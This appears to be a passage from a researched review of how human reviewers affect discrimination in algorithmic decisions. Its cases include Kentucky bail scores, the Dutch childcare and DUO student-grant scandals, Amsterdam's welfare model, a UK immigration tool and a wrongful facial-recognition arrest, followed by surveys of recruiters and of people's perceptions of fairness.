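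The subtraction cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general trend towards leniency. It gives the right answer only if nothing else changed for just one group at the same time. The new law may have violated this condition because it also required judges to consider the ratings, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases, and found that most of the effect remained after adjusting for this.

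In 142,089 cases, the recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the change, judges had released low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races at similar rates. Afterwards, release rates differed even between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

Albright also calculated that if judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so judges' discretion added 6 points to the disparity, more than the scores did.

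### A disparity between judges

Albright found little evidence that individual judges ignored the recommendation more often for Black defendants. After she allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the change, the racial difference shrank by about 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher had a response about 4 points smaller.

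An invented example shows how this works. Each of these two judges treats Black and white defendants in exactly the same way:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Share released without money bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in a mostly white county | 900 | 100 | 60% of each group |
| Judge in a mixed county | 500 | 500 | 40% of each group |

Across both counties, the judges release 740 of 1,400 white defendants (53%) and 260 of 600 Black defendants (43%). An auditor who examined either judge's files alone would find no difference by race. Finding the ten-point gap requires combining both counties' records, which makes this a clear case for system-level oversight.

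Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may have expected the recommendation to give them less political protection if someone they released committed a crime. This is plausible because Kentucky's judges are elected, but other differences between the counties could also explain the pattern. A revised version, Albright (2025), focuses on the overall effect of recommendations and no longer presents the racial difference as a main finding.

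### Overrides in other American courts

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing offenders. The judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but also departed systematically from the recommendations. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. An earlier brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed such recommendations.

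In Virginia, judges departed from the scores in two ways that affected particular groups. Lee and colleagues report that judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. Albright reports that Stevenson and Doleac, like her, found signs that judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

Age can justify these departures in a way that race cannot. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth may raise a defendant's risk score, but a judge may reasonably treat it as a reason for mercy. An unequal override rate may therefore reflect prejudice or a legitimate aim that the score leaves out, and an auditor would have to examine the judges' reasons to find out which.

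Researchers have also run a randomised trial of a bail tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Lee and colleagues report that giving the court the tool's score had little overall effect on decisions. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, which is a serious limitation when judges differ as much as they did in Kentucky.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Two equally accurate models can give the same person different scores. If reviewers follow whichever score they see, the decision about that person may depend on an arbitrary choice by the developers. Lee and colleagues tested for this at a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions round.

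Researchers built two models to predict whether a university would admit an applicant. They used the same method for both, but trained one on a single year of earlier decisions and the other on two years. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different scores to 73% of the applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, a computer randomly selected which model's score the admissions officers would see.

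This design avoids an ethical problem. Researchers could not justify deliberately showing officers an unfairly low score for a real applicant, but here both scores were defensible. When the two differed, chance decided whether the applicant got the better one, and the researchers could measure what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

> Algorithmic sensitivity = admission rate when officers saw the higher score − admission rate when they saw the lower score

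Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, the sensitivity was 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The researchers also found no clear effect for applicants from underrepresented minorities or those who were the first in their family to attend college.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, which rules out a strong effect but not a modest one. The university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an increase of 1.1 points would raise a person's chances by roughly a quarter.

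The university used the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, never as a cut-off. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters, which gave them much more information than participants in the résumé experiment had. These conditions may explain why the officers did not follow the score more closely, but the researchers did not vary them to test this.

Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the officers weighed the score sensibly or hardly used it. Officers who ignored the score would avoid its errors, but they would not be checking it either. The experiment would also miss any bias that both models had learned from the university's past decisions.

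### Passenger matches that reviewers reject

Staff must review every automated match in the EU's passenger-data scheme, and official counts show how often they reject one. The Court of Justice's 2022 judgment on the scheme reportedly states that at least five in six of the people identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

At that rate, staff who reviewed 600 people would clear at least 500 and pass on at most 100. These reviewers were evidently not approving every result, perhaps because many of the errors are easy to recognise. In *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, Irion (2022) points out that booking data often come unverified from airlines' reservation systems, so a match could easily be a different person with a similar name. A reviewer can often settle this by checking another detail, such as a date of birth.

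An official count like this measures how often reviewers disagree with the software, not how accurate either is. It treats a match as false because a reviewer rejected it, so it does not show how many of the 100 people passed on were innocent, or whether any of the 500 cleared were real suspects. A high rejection rate may also reflect poor software more than good reviewers. The figure is also old, and the stricter criteria the Court imposed in 2022 may have changed it.

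Irion's account gives no breakdown by ethnicity, nationality or sex, so even a very high rejection rate is not evidence that review reduces discrimination. If staff rejected the same share of matches in every group, any disparity in the matches would remain unchanged.

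## Case reports from welfare, immigration and policing

Official counts of passenger matches show how often reviewers disagreed with the software, but not whom they cleared. Case reports supply some of the missing detail, because after a scandal or a lawsuit, auditors, journalists and courts can often work out what the software sorted, what the reviewers saw, what power and incentives they had, and who noticed the discrimination.

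### Unexplained scores in Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to find childcare benefit applications that might be inaccurate or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, mainly from inquiries by parliament and the Dutch data protection authority. The model gave each application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent those with the highest scores to an official.

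The official was not told why an application had scored highly, so they had no reasoning to check and could only search the file for faults. These were easy to find, since a missing signature or a late payment to the nursery counted as one. The official could label a parent a fraudster however small the error, and the authorities could then reclaim tens of thousands of euros.

The tax authorities also had to show that their new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost, and clearing a parent did not help them meet that target. A parent's clearance also came too late to prevent all the harm, because the authorities suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone.

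Officials also discriminated without using the model. When 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality came under suspicion, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Removing citizenship from the risk score would not have stopped this.

The Dutch government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since the model gave people higher risk scores for not having Dutch citizenship. But Amnesty does not blame the model for the whole scandal, which also involved harsh recovery rules and officials who refused to explain their decisions. It also does not compare the share of non-citizens before and after manual review, so the case does not establish whether officials widened the disparity in the scores.

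Parents, lawyers, whistle-blowers, journalists and the National Ombudsman raised the alarm, and the affair became a public scandal in 2018. It brought down the government in January 2021. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and the government was still settling claims in 2025.

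### Student grants: staff who widened the gap

A second Dutch case has the figures that the childcare case lacks. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents, and it checks whether they do. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO gave more than 350,000 students a risk score between 2012 and 2023. A simple set of rules with three criteria gave higher scores to younger students, vocational students and students who lived near their parents.

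A DUO employee then went down a regional list in order of score and chose whom to check. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that employees looked at students' social media and at who else lived at the address. Inspectors visited the students the employees selected.

*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, followed students through each stage. The national statistics office supplied group totals for students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. The table gives their share at each stage in 2014.

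| Stage | Students with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 22% |
| Rated high-risk by the score | 36% |
| Selected by staff for a check | 63% |
| Visited, with no misuse found | 46% |
| Visited, with misuse recorded | 86% |

Manual selection widened the disparity. The score rated students with a non-European background as high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff selected them 6.2 times as often. Among students rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. Among students rated low-risk, they were 1.8 times as likely.

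The 2019 figures point even more clearly to the manual step. Students with a non-European background made up 38% of the high-risk group that year, about the same as their 39% share of all recipients, but 69% of those staff selected. However, DUO had no risk rating for about a fifth of recipients, most of whom had a non-European background. Among recipients with a rating, students with a non-European background were rated high-risk about 1.4 times as often as everyone else. The ratio after manual selection was 3.6.

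### Prejudice or instructions?

Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual employees were prejudiced, though its data could not settle the question. DUO's work instructions may explain much of the result. They excluded student houses from home visits, which protected many students who had moved away to university. Staff also considered whether a student was registered with relatives and how far away the parents lived. That distance was already part of the score, so students who lived near their parents were penalised for it twice.

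Living near one's parents was a proxy for migration background. In 2014, 42% of recipients who lived within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European background, compared with 11% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. An employee who carefully followed the instructions and felt no hostility towards anyone could still discriminate indirectly.

According to Algorithm Audit, about 60% of home visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to other students. These figures might seem to vindicate the staff, because if they had selected the first group on weaker evidence, visits to that group should have ended in a finding of misuse less often.

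However, a finding of misuse was also a judgement by officials. DUO could withdraw a grant without hard evidence, and according to Erasmus Magazine, a few conversations with neighbours could be enough. DUO lost one in four of the court cases that students brought. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) lists bias during the visits and a real difference in misuse among the possible explanations. Random checks could have distinguished between these two, but DUO's random samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small.

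Honest students bore an unequal burden, whatever the true rate of misuse. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so review after the decision did not add to the disparity. It did not remove the disparity either, because it corrected individual decisions without changing how students were selected. About four in five of the students who objected had a non-European background.

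### How the DUO disparity came to light

Investico, a Dutch investigative newsroom, surveyed lawyers in 2023 and reported that 97% of their court cases about alleged misuse of the grant involved students with a migration background. Members of the lower house of parliament asked the education minister about that figure. The minister had already announced an external inquiry.

The disparity had by then gone unnoticed for more than ten years. DUO's staff saw one student at a time, and the agency held no data on ethnic origin. Holstege and colleagues offer a partial solution for organisations in this position. Their software looks for clusters of people whom a system treats differently, without using protected traits. On DUO's data, the cluster with the highest risk ratings consisted largely of vocational students who lived near their parents. This would have given an analyst a specific group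 to investigate, though the analyst would still have had to ask who those students were.

In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and set aside €61 million for compensation. When members of the Tweede Kamer asked about the finding that manual selection had made the bias worse, the minister said he regretted it and would take it into account when designing a new process. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, 2026).

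### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Unlike DUO, the city of Amsterdam tested its model for bias before using it on real applicants. Smart Check, a machine-learning model, scored welfare applications on 15 features and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. The features did not include gender or ethnic origin. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results, using group totals that the city calculated for the journalists.

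Caseworkers had three roles in the system:

- Their past investigations supplied the training data. The city admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement.
- They judged whether the model's flags were right, and those judgements became the measure of its accuracy and bias.
- During the pilot, an employee checked each flagged application, according to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

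The model took over the initial screening, so staff no longer decided which applications looked suspicious. Investigators could ask a flagged applicant for bank statements, call them in for a meeting or visit their home. They could also clear the applicant, but only after an investigation that might be distressing.

The city therefore tried to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

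| Process | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Manual screening | Women, and people with only Dutch nationality |
| First model, tested without consequences | People without Dutch citizenship (30% more often) and people with a non-Western nationality (nearly twice as often) |
| Model after correction, before the pilot | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationalities |
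| Corrected model in the live pilot, June to August 2023 | Women (22% more often than men), and people with Dutch nationality |

To correct the first model, developers reweighted past cases in the training data. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, cases that had needed investigation counted for less, and cases that had not needed it counted for more. This worked in testing, but the bias reversed in the pilot.

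Nobody has established why. The model may have behaved differently with new applicants, and with three months of applications, the result could be partly due to chance. Investigators' judgements may also have contributed, because they determined which flags counted as wrong. The groups that the city wrongly investigated more often in the pilot were the same as under manual screening, so the model's weights may not fully explain the result.

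Whether the first model seemed harder on Dutch or non-Dutch applicants also depended on the measure. It flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, but 33% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% of those on Dutch applicants. An investigator who kept track of mistaken flags might have concluded that the model was harder on Dutch people, although it was harder on non-Dutch people by the city's measure.

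Amsterdam stopped the project in November 2023. Besides showing new biases, the model had increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce. It was also barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports also notes that a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the plan beforehand.

This is the clearest success among these cases, and it came from system-level oversight. The city found the problem itself because it had decided in advance what to measure and was willing to abandon the model.

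### An immigration tool that made agreement easier

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) on people who may be liable to detention or removal. It applies "business rules" to their records and recommends what officials should consider next. The rules cover matters such as removals, bail conditions and access to services. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool saves staff from "searching for the next suitable action or record to consider".

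The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the regulator. Drawing on these documents, the group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Rejected recommendations also remain open to change for longer than accepted ones.

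The account comes from a critic of the tool but is based on the Home Office's own documents. In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for people in immigration detention similarly say that officials sometimes accept recommendations "without any reasons given".

The first rule creates the risk that Sterz and colleagues warned about, because rejecting a recommendation takes longer than accepting it. Suppose an official doubts 10 of the day's 40 recommendations and needs 10 minutes to explain each rejection in writing. Rejecting all 10 would take an hour and 40 minutes, while accepting them would take no extra time. An official with a backlog will tend to reject only the most obvious mistakes. In signal detection terms, the rule raises the reviewer's threshold for rejecting a recommendation without increasing their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell wrong recommendations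 from right ones.

It also leaves an uneven record, in which a manager can examine the reasons for every rejected recommendation but finds none for a bad one that an official accepted. The time limits add to this imbalance by giving officials longer to withdraw a rejection than an acceptance.

Asking officials to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation can discourage arbitrary or prejudiced overrides and help developers find faults. An extra step also does not always stop a determined reviewer, as the American child-welfare hotlines showed. But the Home Office could get the same benefits by asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation.

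Errors in the records make this a practical concern. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which immigration records contained the wrong name, photograph or status. An attentive official who reads the file could catch many of these errors, given enough time.

It is unknown whether IPIC discriminates. The Home Office released an equality assessment with parts blacked out, and it has not published how often officials reject IPIC's recommendations for people of different nationalities. In 2020, it withdrew an earlier algorithm for sorting visa applications, under threat of a lawsuit over the algorithm's treatment of certain nationalities.

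Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) asks the regulator to assess IPIC and a related tool that recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The group estimates that the two tools have processed the data of tens of thousands of people. It argues that human involvement is sometimes so limited that decisions are in effect solely automated. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the complaint.

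### A false match that three people accepted

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed. Someone had stolen watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in October 2018. A state police examiner ran a blurry security camera image through facial recognition software, which returned a ranked list of 243 photographs. An old driving licence photograph of Williams was ninth, and the examiner judged it the best match.

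A Detroit detective then put Williams's picture in a line-up of six photographs and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She had seen the theft only on the recording, but she picked Williams. The detective obtained an arrest warrant without finding out where Williams had been during the theft. Police held him for about 30 hours.

The three human checks were much weaker than their number suggests, because none was independent of the software. A facial recognition search finds people who look like the person in the image. If the real thief is not in the database, the search will still return lookalikes, and a person who compares the pictures is likely to be misled by the same resemblance. Williams was in the line-up because he looked like the man in the recording, so the line-up only tested that resemblance again.

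The detective had, or could have got, information that the examiner and the contractor lacked. Checking an alibi, phone records or a witness's account would have tested the match against evidence other than a face. The detective also had the authority to drop the lead, but police are rewarded more visibly for making an arrest than for sensibly dropping a lead.

Williams discovered the error himself during questioning, by holding the security camera image next to his face. He sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows from one. They must have other evidence linking the person to the crime, so the settlement gives reviewers better evidence instead of just adding another reviewer.

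It takes tests on many faces, not one arrest, to establish that the software was worse at recognising Black people, although most Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match are Black. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search the Police National Database and published the results in December 2025. At a low matching threshold, searches for people who were not in the database still produced a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

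As a safeguard, the Home Office pointed to trained staff who visually check every possible match. If those staff rejected 90% of false matches in every group, about 4 white people and 550 Black people would still be wrongly put forward in 100,000 searches for people who are not in the database. The ratio between the groups would be the same as without the check. The judges in *Bridges* had refused to let a check of this kind replace testing for bias.

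Police leaders had a more direct remedy, which was to raise the matching threshold. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that the National Police Chiefs' Council did this after learning of the bias, and that the change greatly reduced it. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. After forces complained that they were losing leads, the council reversed the change, accepting more unequal errors in return for more leads. Officers were left to deal with the additional false matches one by one.

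### South Africa: a grant with no caseworker

In all these cases, somebody at least had the chance to look at a file. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant often lacked even that safeguard. The government introduced it in May 2020 for people with almost no income, and it pays 370 rand (about $23) a month. Under regulations from 2022, people could apply only online. Automated checks compared their details with bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases the result was final. Rejected applicants could appeal, but only online.

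South Africa's social grant checks treated any deposit in an applicant's account as evidence of income, which caused mistakes. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley notes that the money might have been a loan, or the applicant might have received it on behalf of somebody else. A caseworker could have found this out by asking the applicant, but the system had no such step.

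The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new application process. His explanation is probably too simple, because the regulations changed several things at once, and some of those who lost the grant may not have qualified. He is also legal director of an organisation supporting the court challenge.

The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought the case in 2023. On 23 January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. It found that the system unfairly excluded eligible people and affected their rights to equality and social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026, according to Wits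 University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026).

Poverty was the main cause of exclusion in this case. Someone without a phone or data to apply online was at a disadvantage whatever their race or sex. A human reviewer at the end of the process would not have helped people who never managed to apply. For those who did apply, reviewers could have corrected many mistakes, but checking millions of applications by hand would have required a very large staff. A more realistic design would automatically approve clear cases and send doubtful refusals to a person.

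Adding a person to the South African checks would probably have made them fairer, because the typical mistake was a misread deposit that the applicant could explain. At DUO, by contrast, people made the outcome less equal, because their instructions directed them towards the same group as the score did. Having a reviewer matters less than what information the reviewer has that the software lacks, and how the reviewer is told to use it.

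### Why the cases cannot give a failure rate

Case reports are good evidence of how review fails. They document incentives, instructions and time limits that a laboratory experiment leaves out, and DUO's records trace a disparity through each stage of a real process. They are poor evidence of how often review fails, because of the way cases become public:

> Failures that become public = systems with reviewers × share in which review fails × share of failures that someone exposes

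Counting public scandals is not enough to estimate how often human review fails. Ten scandals could come from 1,000 systems if review fails in 10% of them and journalists expose one failure in ten, or if it fails in half of them and journalists expose one failure in fifty.

Counting scandals could overstate or understate how often human review fails. Successful reviews seldom become news. When a caseworker clears an honest claimant, the payment arrives a few days late, and the claimant may never learn that a computer had flagged the claim. Many failures also go unnoticed. DUO's went undetected for more than a decade and came to light because students went to court and their lawyers compared cases. People facing removal from a country have less opportunity to do that.

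These cases also lack a comparison group. The childcare officials worked with unexplained scores and under pressure to recover money, but it is unclear how far those conditions were to blame. Investigators rarely examine an agency where nothing has gone wrong, so they cannot say how many reviewers work under similar conditions and still treat people fairly.

Public registers of algorithms could help estimate how often human review reduces disparities. For example, an auditor could draw systems at random from the Dutch register and measure each one's disparities before and after review, as Algorithm Audit did at DUO. The sample would be limited to systems that agencies had chosen or been required to list, but it would include those where the reviewers did their job.

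## Interviews and surveys of reviewers and affected people

Records of decisions rarely show whether reviewers felt free to disagree with a system, or whether the people they judged thought the process was fair, so researchers have asked both groups. Their answers are good evidence about pressure and trust, but weaker evidence about how much a system influenced reviewers' decisions, because people often misjudge what sways them. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, for example, professionals who said they relied on the AI followed it no more than those who said they did not.

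### Recruiters who feel in control

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters about generative AI, which produces text such as summaries and interview questions. They found 19 of the recruiters by writing to 560 people identified through LinkedIn job adverts, and the other three through acquaintances and referrals. The interviews took place between September and December 2025 and lasted about an hour. Recruiters reconstructed their most recent hire, which encouraged them to describe what they had done and not just their company's policy.

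The recruiters overwhelmingly believed that they alone made the hiring decisions. One director of recruitment said his team did not use AI for any "real decisions in hiring". Yet the team had Google's Gemini transcribe conversations with the hiring manager, then write the interview questions and the rubric for scoring candidates. He said the team did not have to do "too much beyond that".

Others had handed part of the selection over to software. One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" send applicants to interview if her AI agent had approved them, but she still felt in control because she gave the agent its instructions and remained responsible. Another saw no need to double-check the applicants her software filtered out. A third pasted AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the full transcripts.

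Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the questions, criteria and information before anyone makes a decision. This can introduce discrimination that an ordinary audit would miss. For example, if an AI-written rubric awards points for unbroken employment, a recruiter who applies it honestly will mark down many women who took time out to raise children. Because the AI made no recommendation about these applicants, an auditor has no automated result to compare with the recruiter's decision. An employer could detect the problem by giving the same applications to two groups of recruiters, one using the AI's rubric and the other using a rubric the manager wrote.

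These practices would also differ under the legal tests. In Britain, the ICO would probably regard the filter's unchecked rejections as solely automated. Decisions made with the rubric would not count as solely automated, because a person assesses every candidate.

### A return to gut feeling

AI also affected the judgements that recruiters still made themselves. Many applicants now use it to tailor their CVs, so some recruiters had become suspicious of CVs that matched the job too well. One treated words in bold type as a "yellow flag". Recruiters resorted to "gut instinct", "vibe checks" and a sense of who would fit the company's culture. Several saw this as the part of the job that AI could not do. Earlier research has linked judgements of cultural fit to bias, and one recruiter acknowledged that such judgements left "so much room" for bias.

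In a contrasting example, a chief executive was reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the woman. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well in a take-home test.

Recruiters may also lose the skills they need to check the software. The director's team once ranked candidates badly because they used an AI-written rubric without noticing that one item, about seventh on the list, did not belong. A recruiter with a year's experience worried that she couldn't do her job without ChatGPT. Several recruiters had little choice about using AI because their employers had made it a company goal.

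The study gives better evidence of how AI enters recruiters' work than of how often it does harm. All 22 recruiters had used generative AI in hiring, three withheld details because of company policy, and the researchers did not examine who got the jobs. The researchers suggest requiring recruiters to explain their own reasoning before they see the AI's output. This would help with summaries and scores, but less with a rubric, because the recruiter would still be reasoning from criteria the AI had chosen.

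### Child-welfare workers under pressure to agree

Public officials in an older study described nearly the opposite experience. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, whose screening tool Cheng also studied. The screeners answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them recommend whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The researchers watched 32 calls and asked workers to think aloud as they used the score.

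Workers relied on the score less when they knew something it left out, such as the details of the new allegation. They also saw a mismatch between their task, deciding whether a report needs an investigation, and the model's, predicting whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by some of the same researchers, quotes a worker who objected that someone's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

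Supervisors had to go through an override process to dismiss a report with a score of 18 or more. In its review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow the score, were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it, and believed that managers discounted their feedback. Screeners did not know which data the model used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to find out, and one asked a researcher to explain it.

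The pressure to follow the tool's scores had limits. The county's review cites an earlier study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the scores that were supposed to trigger an investigation. The county runs the tool and has an interest in defending it, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that workers simply do what the tool suggests.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that organisational pressure, time limits and scarce resources determine how officials carry out such decisions, and that isolated laboratory tasks do not capture these conditions. The Allegheny interviews support this argument.

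### What makes a process seem fair

Affected people seem to value the right to challenge a decision more than the knowledge that somebody has checked it. In Yurrita, Draws and colleagues' *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), 267 online participants read that a bank had rejected a loan application from a fictional customer called Kim. The researchers randomly varied three features of the process:

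- whether the bank explained the rejection;
- whether an employee checked the system's decision when its confidence was low;
- whether Kim could contest the result and, if so, how.

Explanations improved participants' ratings of the information Kim received, and the right to contest improved their ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no clear effect on their ratings of the procedure. The data were about seven times as likely under the assumption that oversight had no effect as under the assumption that it had one. In an unplanned analysis, oversight slightly lowered participants' ratings of how consistent and unbiased the procedure was.

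Participants did not think Kim had much say, even when Kim had a right to contest. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Kim's options after the rejection | Kim had a voice | Kim could influence the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No right to contest | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information, for reconsideration by the same system | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different person for a new decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

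Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a clearer benefit from involving a person. They asked 223 people about a city's use of AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's result led directly to a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the result and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the version with the civil servant about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale because they thought it was more capable and had more integrity. They also rated it as more benevolent, though still below the midpoint.

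The civil servant's larger role may explain the difference between the two experiments. The bank employee checked only the decisions the system was unsure about, while the civil servant made every final decision. The researchers favour this explanation but note that they measured perceptions differently in the second experiment. Describing both roles to participants in the same setting would test the explanation directly.

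### Why people ask for a human

Participants in the loan experiment could add comments, and 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already included some. Some thought a person would be more flexible in borderline cases or show compassion, and 47 wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with somebody. Only 13 said that a person should make every final decision. Others saw advantages in automation. Its speed appealed to 47, and 39 thought it would help to remove human bias.

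These were voluntary comments from paid online participants, so the numbers do not measure how many people in the wider population want a human decision-maker. The comments do show that people want different things from a human decision-maker. For example, a customer who wants to talk about special circumstances will get little from an employee who silently checks low-confidence decisions.

Yurrita also reports on interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes. They wanted help understanding and contesting a decision, and they wanted the appropriate people to be responsible for it.

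### Who gets the blame

People readily blame organisations for algorithmic discrimination even when no reviewer is involved. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three experiments with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, participants read about a technology firm whose hiring AI rejected Taylor, an applicant for a software developer job. Some read no reason for the rejection, while others read that Taylor lacked experience or that the AI had rejected her because she was a woman. All participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the firm deserved.

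The sexist reason increased blame for the developer and the firm, but not for the AI. Citing Taylor's lack of experience made no clear difference compared with giving no reason. The other two experiments, about a hospital that used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, gave broadly similar results. When the patient died, blame rose most for the hospital.

This weakens one form of the argument that a reviewer makes decisions accountable, because participants found a person or organisation to blame even without one. Some did see the lack of a reviewer as a fault. When asked to justify how much they blamed the AI, about a fifth of those whose answers the researchers could classify said that somebody should have been overseeing it or that its user was responsible. These participants blamed the firm or hospital more than other participants did.

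The experiments do not test Elish's fear that the nearest person absorbs the blame, because the "user" was always an organisation. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may assign more blame to those with more control. They cite research in which people held the user of a car more responsible for a crash when the car was not fully autonomous. By the same logic, adding a caseworker might shift some blame from the agency to the caseworker. Researchers could test this by giving participants the same story with and without a caseworker who approved the refusal.

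Public blame also depends on someone discovering the discrimination. Lima and colleagues told some participants that Taylor's sex was the reason. If a real system used a proxy for sex, the stated reason might be only that she lacked experience, and participants who read that reason blamed the firm no more than those who read no reason.

### Why perceptions cannot replace outcome data

A reviewer's sense of control is poor evidence that review prevents discrimination. Reviewers can report only the influences they notice, and the recruiters did not notice how much the AI's rubrics and summaries shaped their judgements. A reviewer with complete control may also use it to discriminate, as in Sterz and colleagues' hypothetical example of a racist admissions officer.

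Fairness ratings have a different weakness, because the people giving them may know too little about a process to judge whether it discriminates. Participants in the loan experiment knew about only one rejection, and the researchers had deliberately left out Kim's gender and age, so participants could not tell whether the bank rejected women more often than men. They were also rating a description of the process, so a bank that offered appeals but dismissed every one would have received the same rating.

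Surveys of real customers would avoid that second problem but create another, because people tend to think a process is fairer when it favours them. Suppose 80% of a bank's customers belong to a group that it treats well and rate its fairness at 6 out of 7, while the other 20% rate it at 3. The average would be a respectable 5.4. The bank would see the difference only if it separated the ratings by group, and it would still need its lending records to find out whether discrimination explained the gap.

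Perceptions can also be too pessimistic. The county's review describes discussion groups in which 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, raised concerns that such risk models perpetuate racism. Yet Rittenhouse (2026) found that Allegheny's tool reduced the differences between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. Cheng's study found that the workers who felt pressed to agree with the score also narrowed its racial gap, and GroupLens credits them with this whether or not they intended it.

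The county's conclusion that many of the participants' concerns "did not appear justified" is too broad. A smaller racial gap addresses the claim that the tool made racial disparities worse, but not the participants' complaints about wider surveillance or their demand that families have more say in how the county uses such tools. Complaints can also show an agency where to look, as lawyers' accounts of their clients did at DUO.
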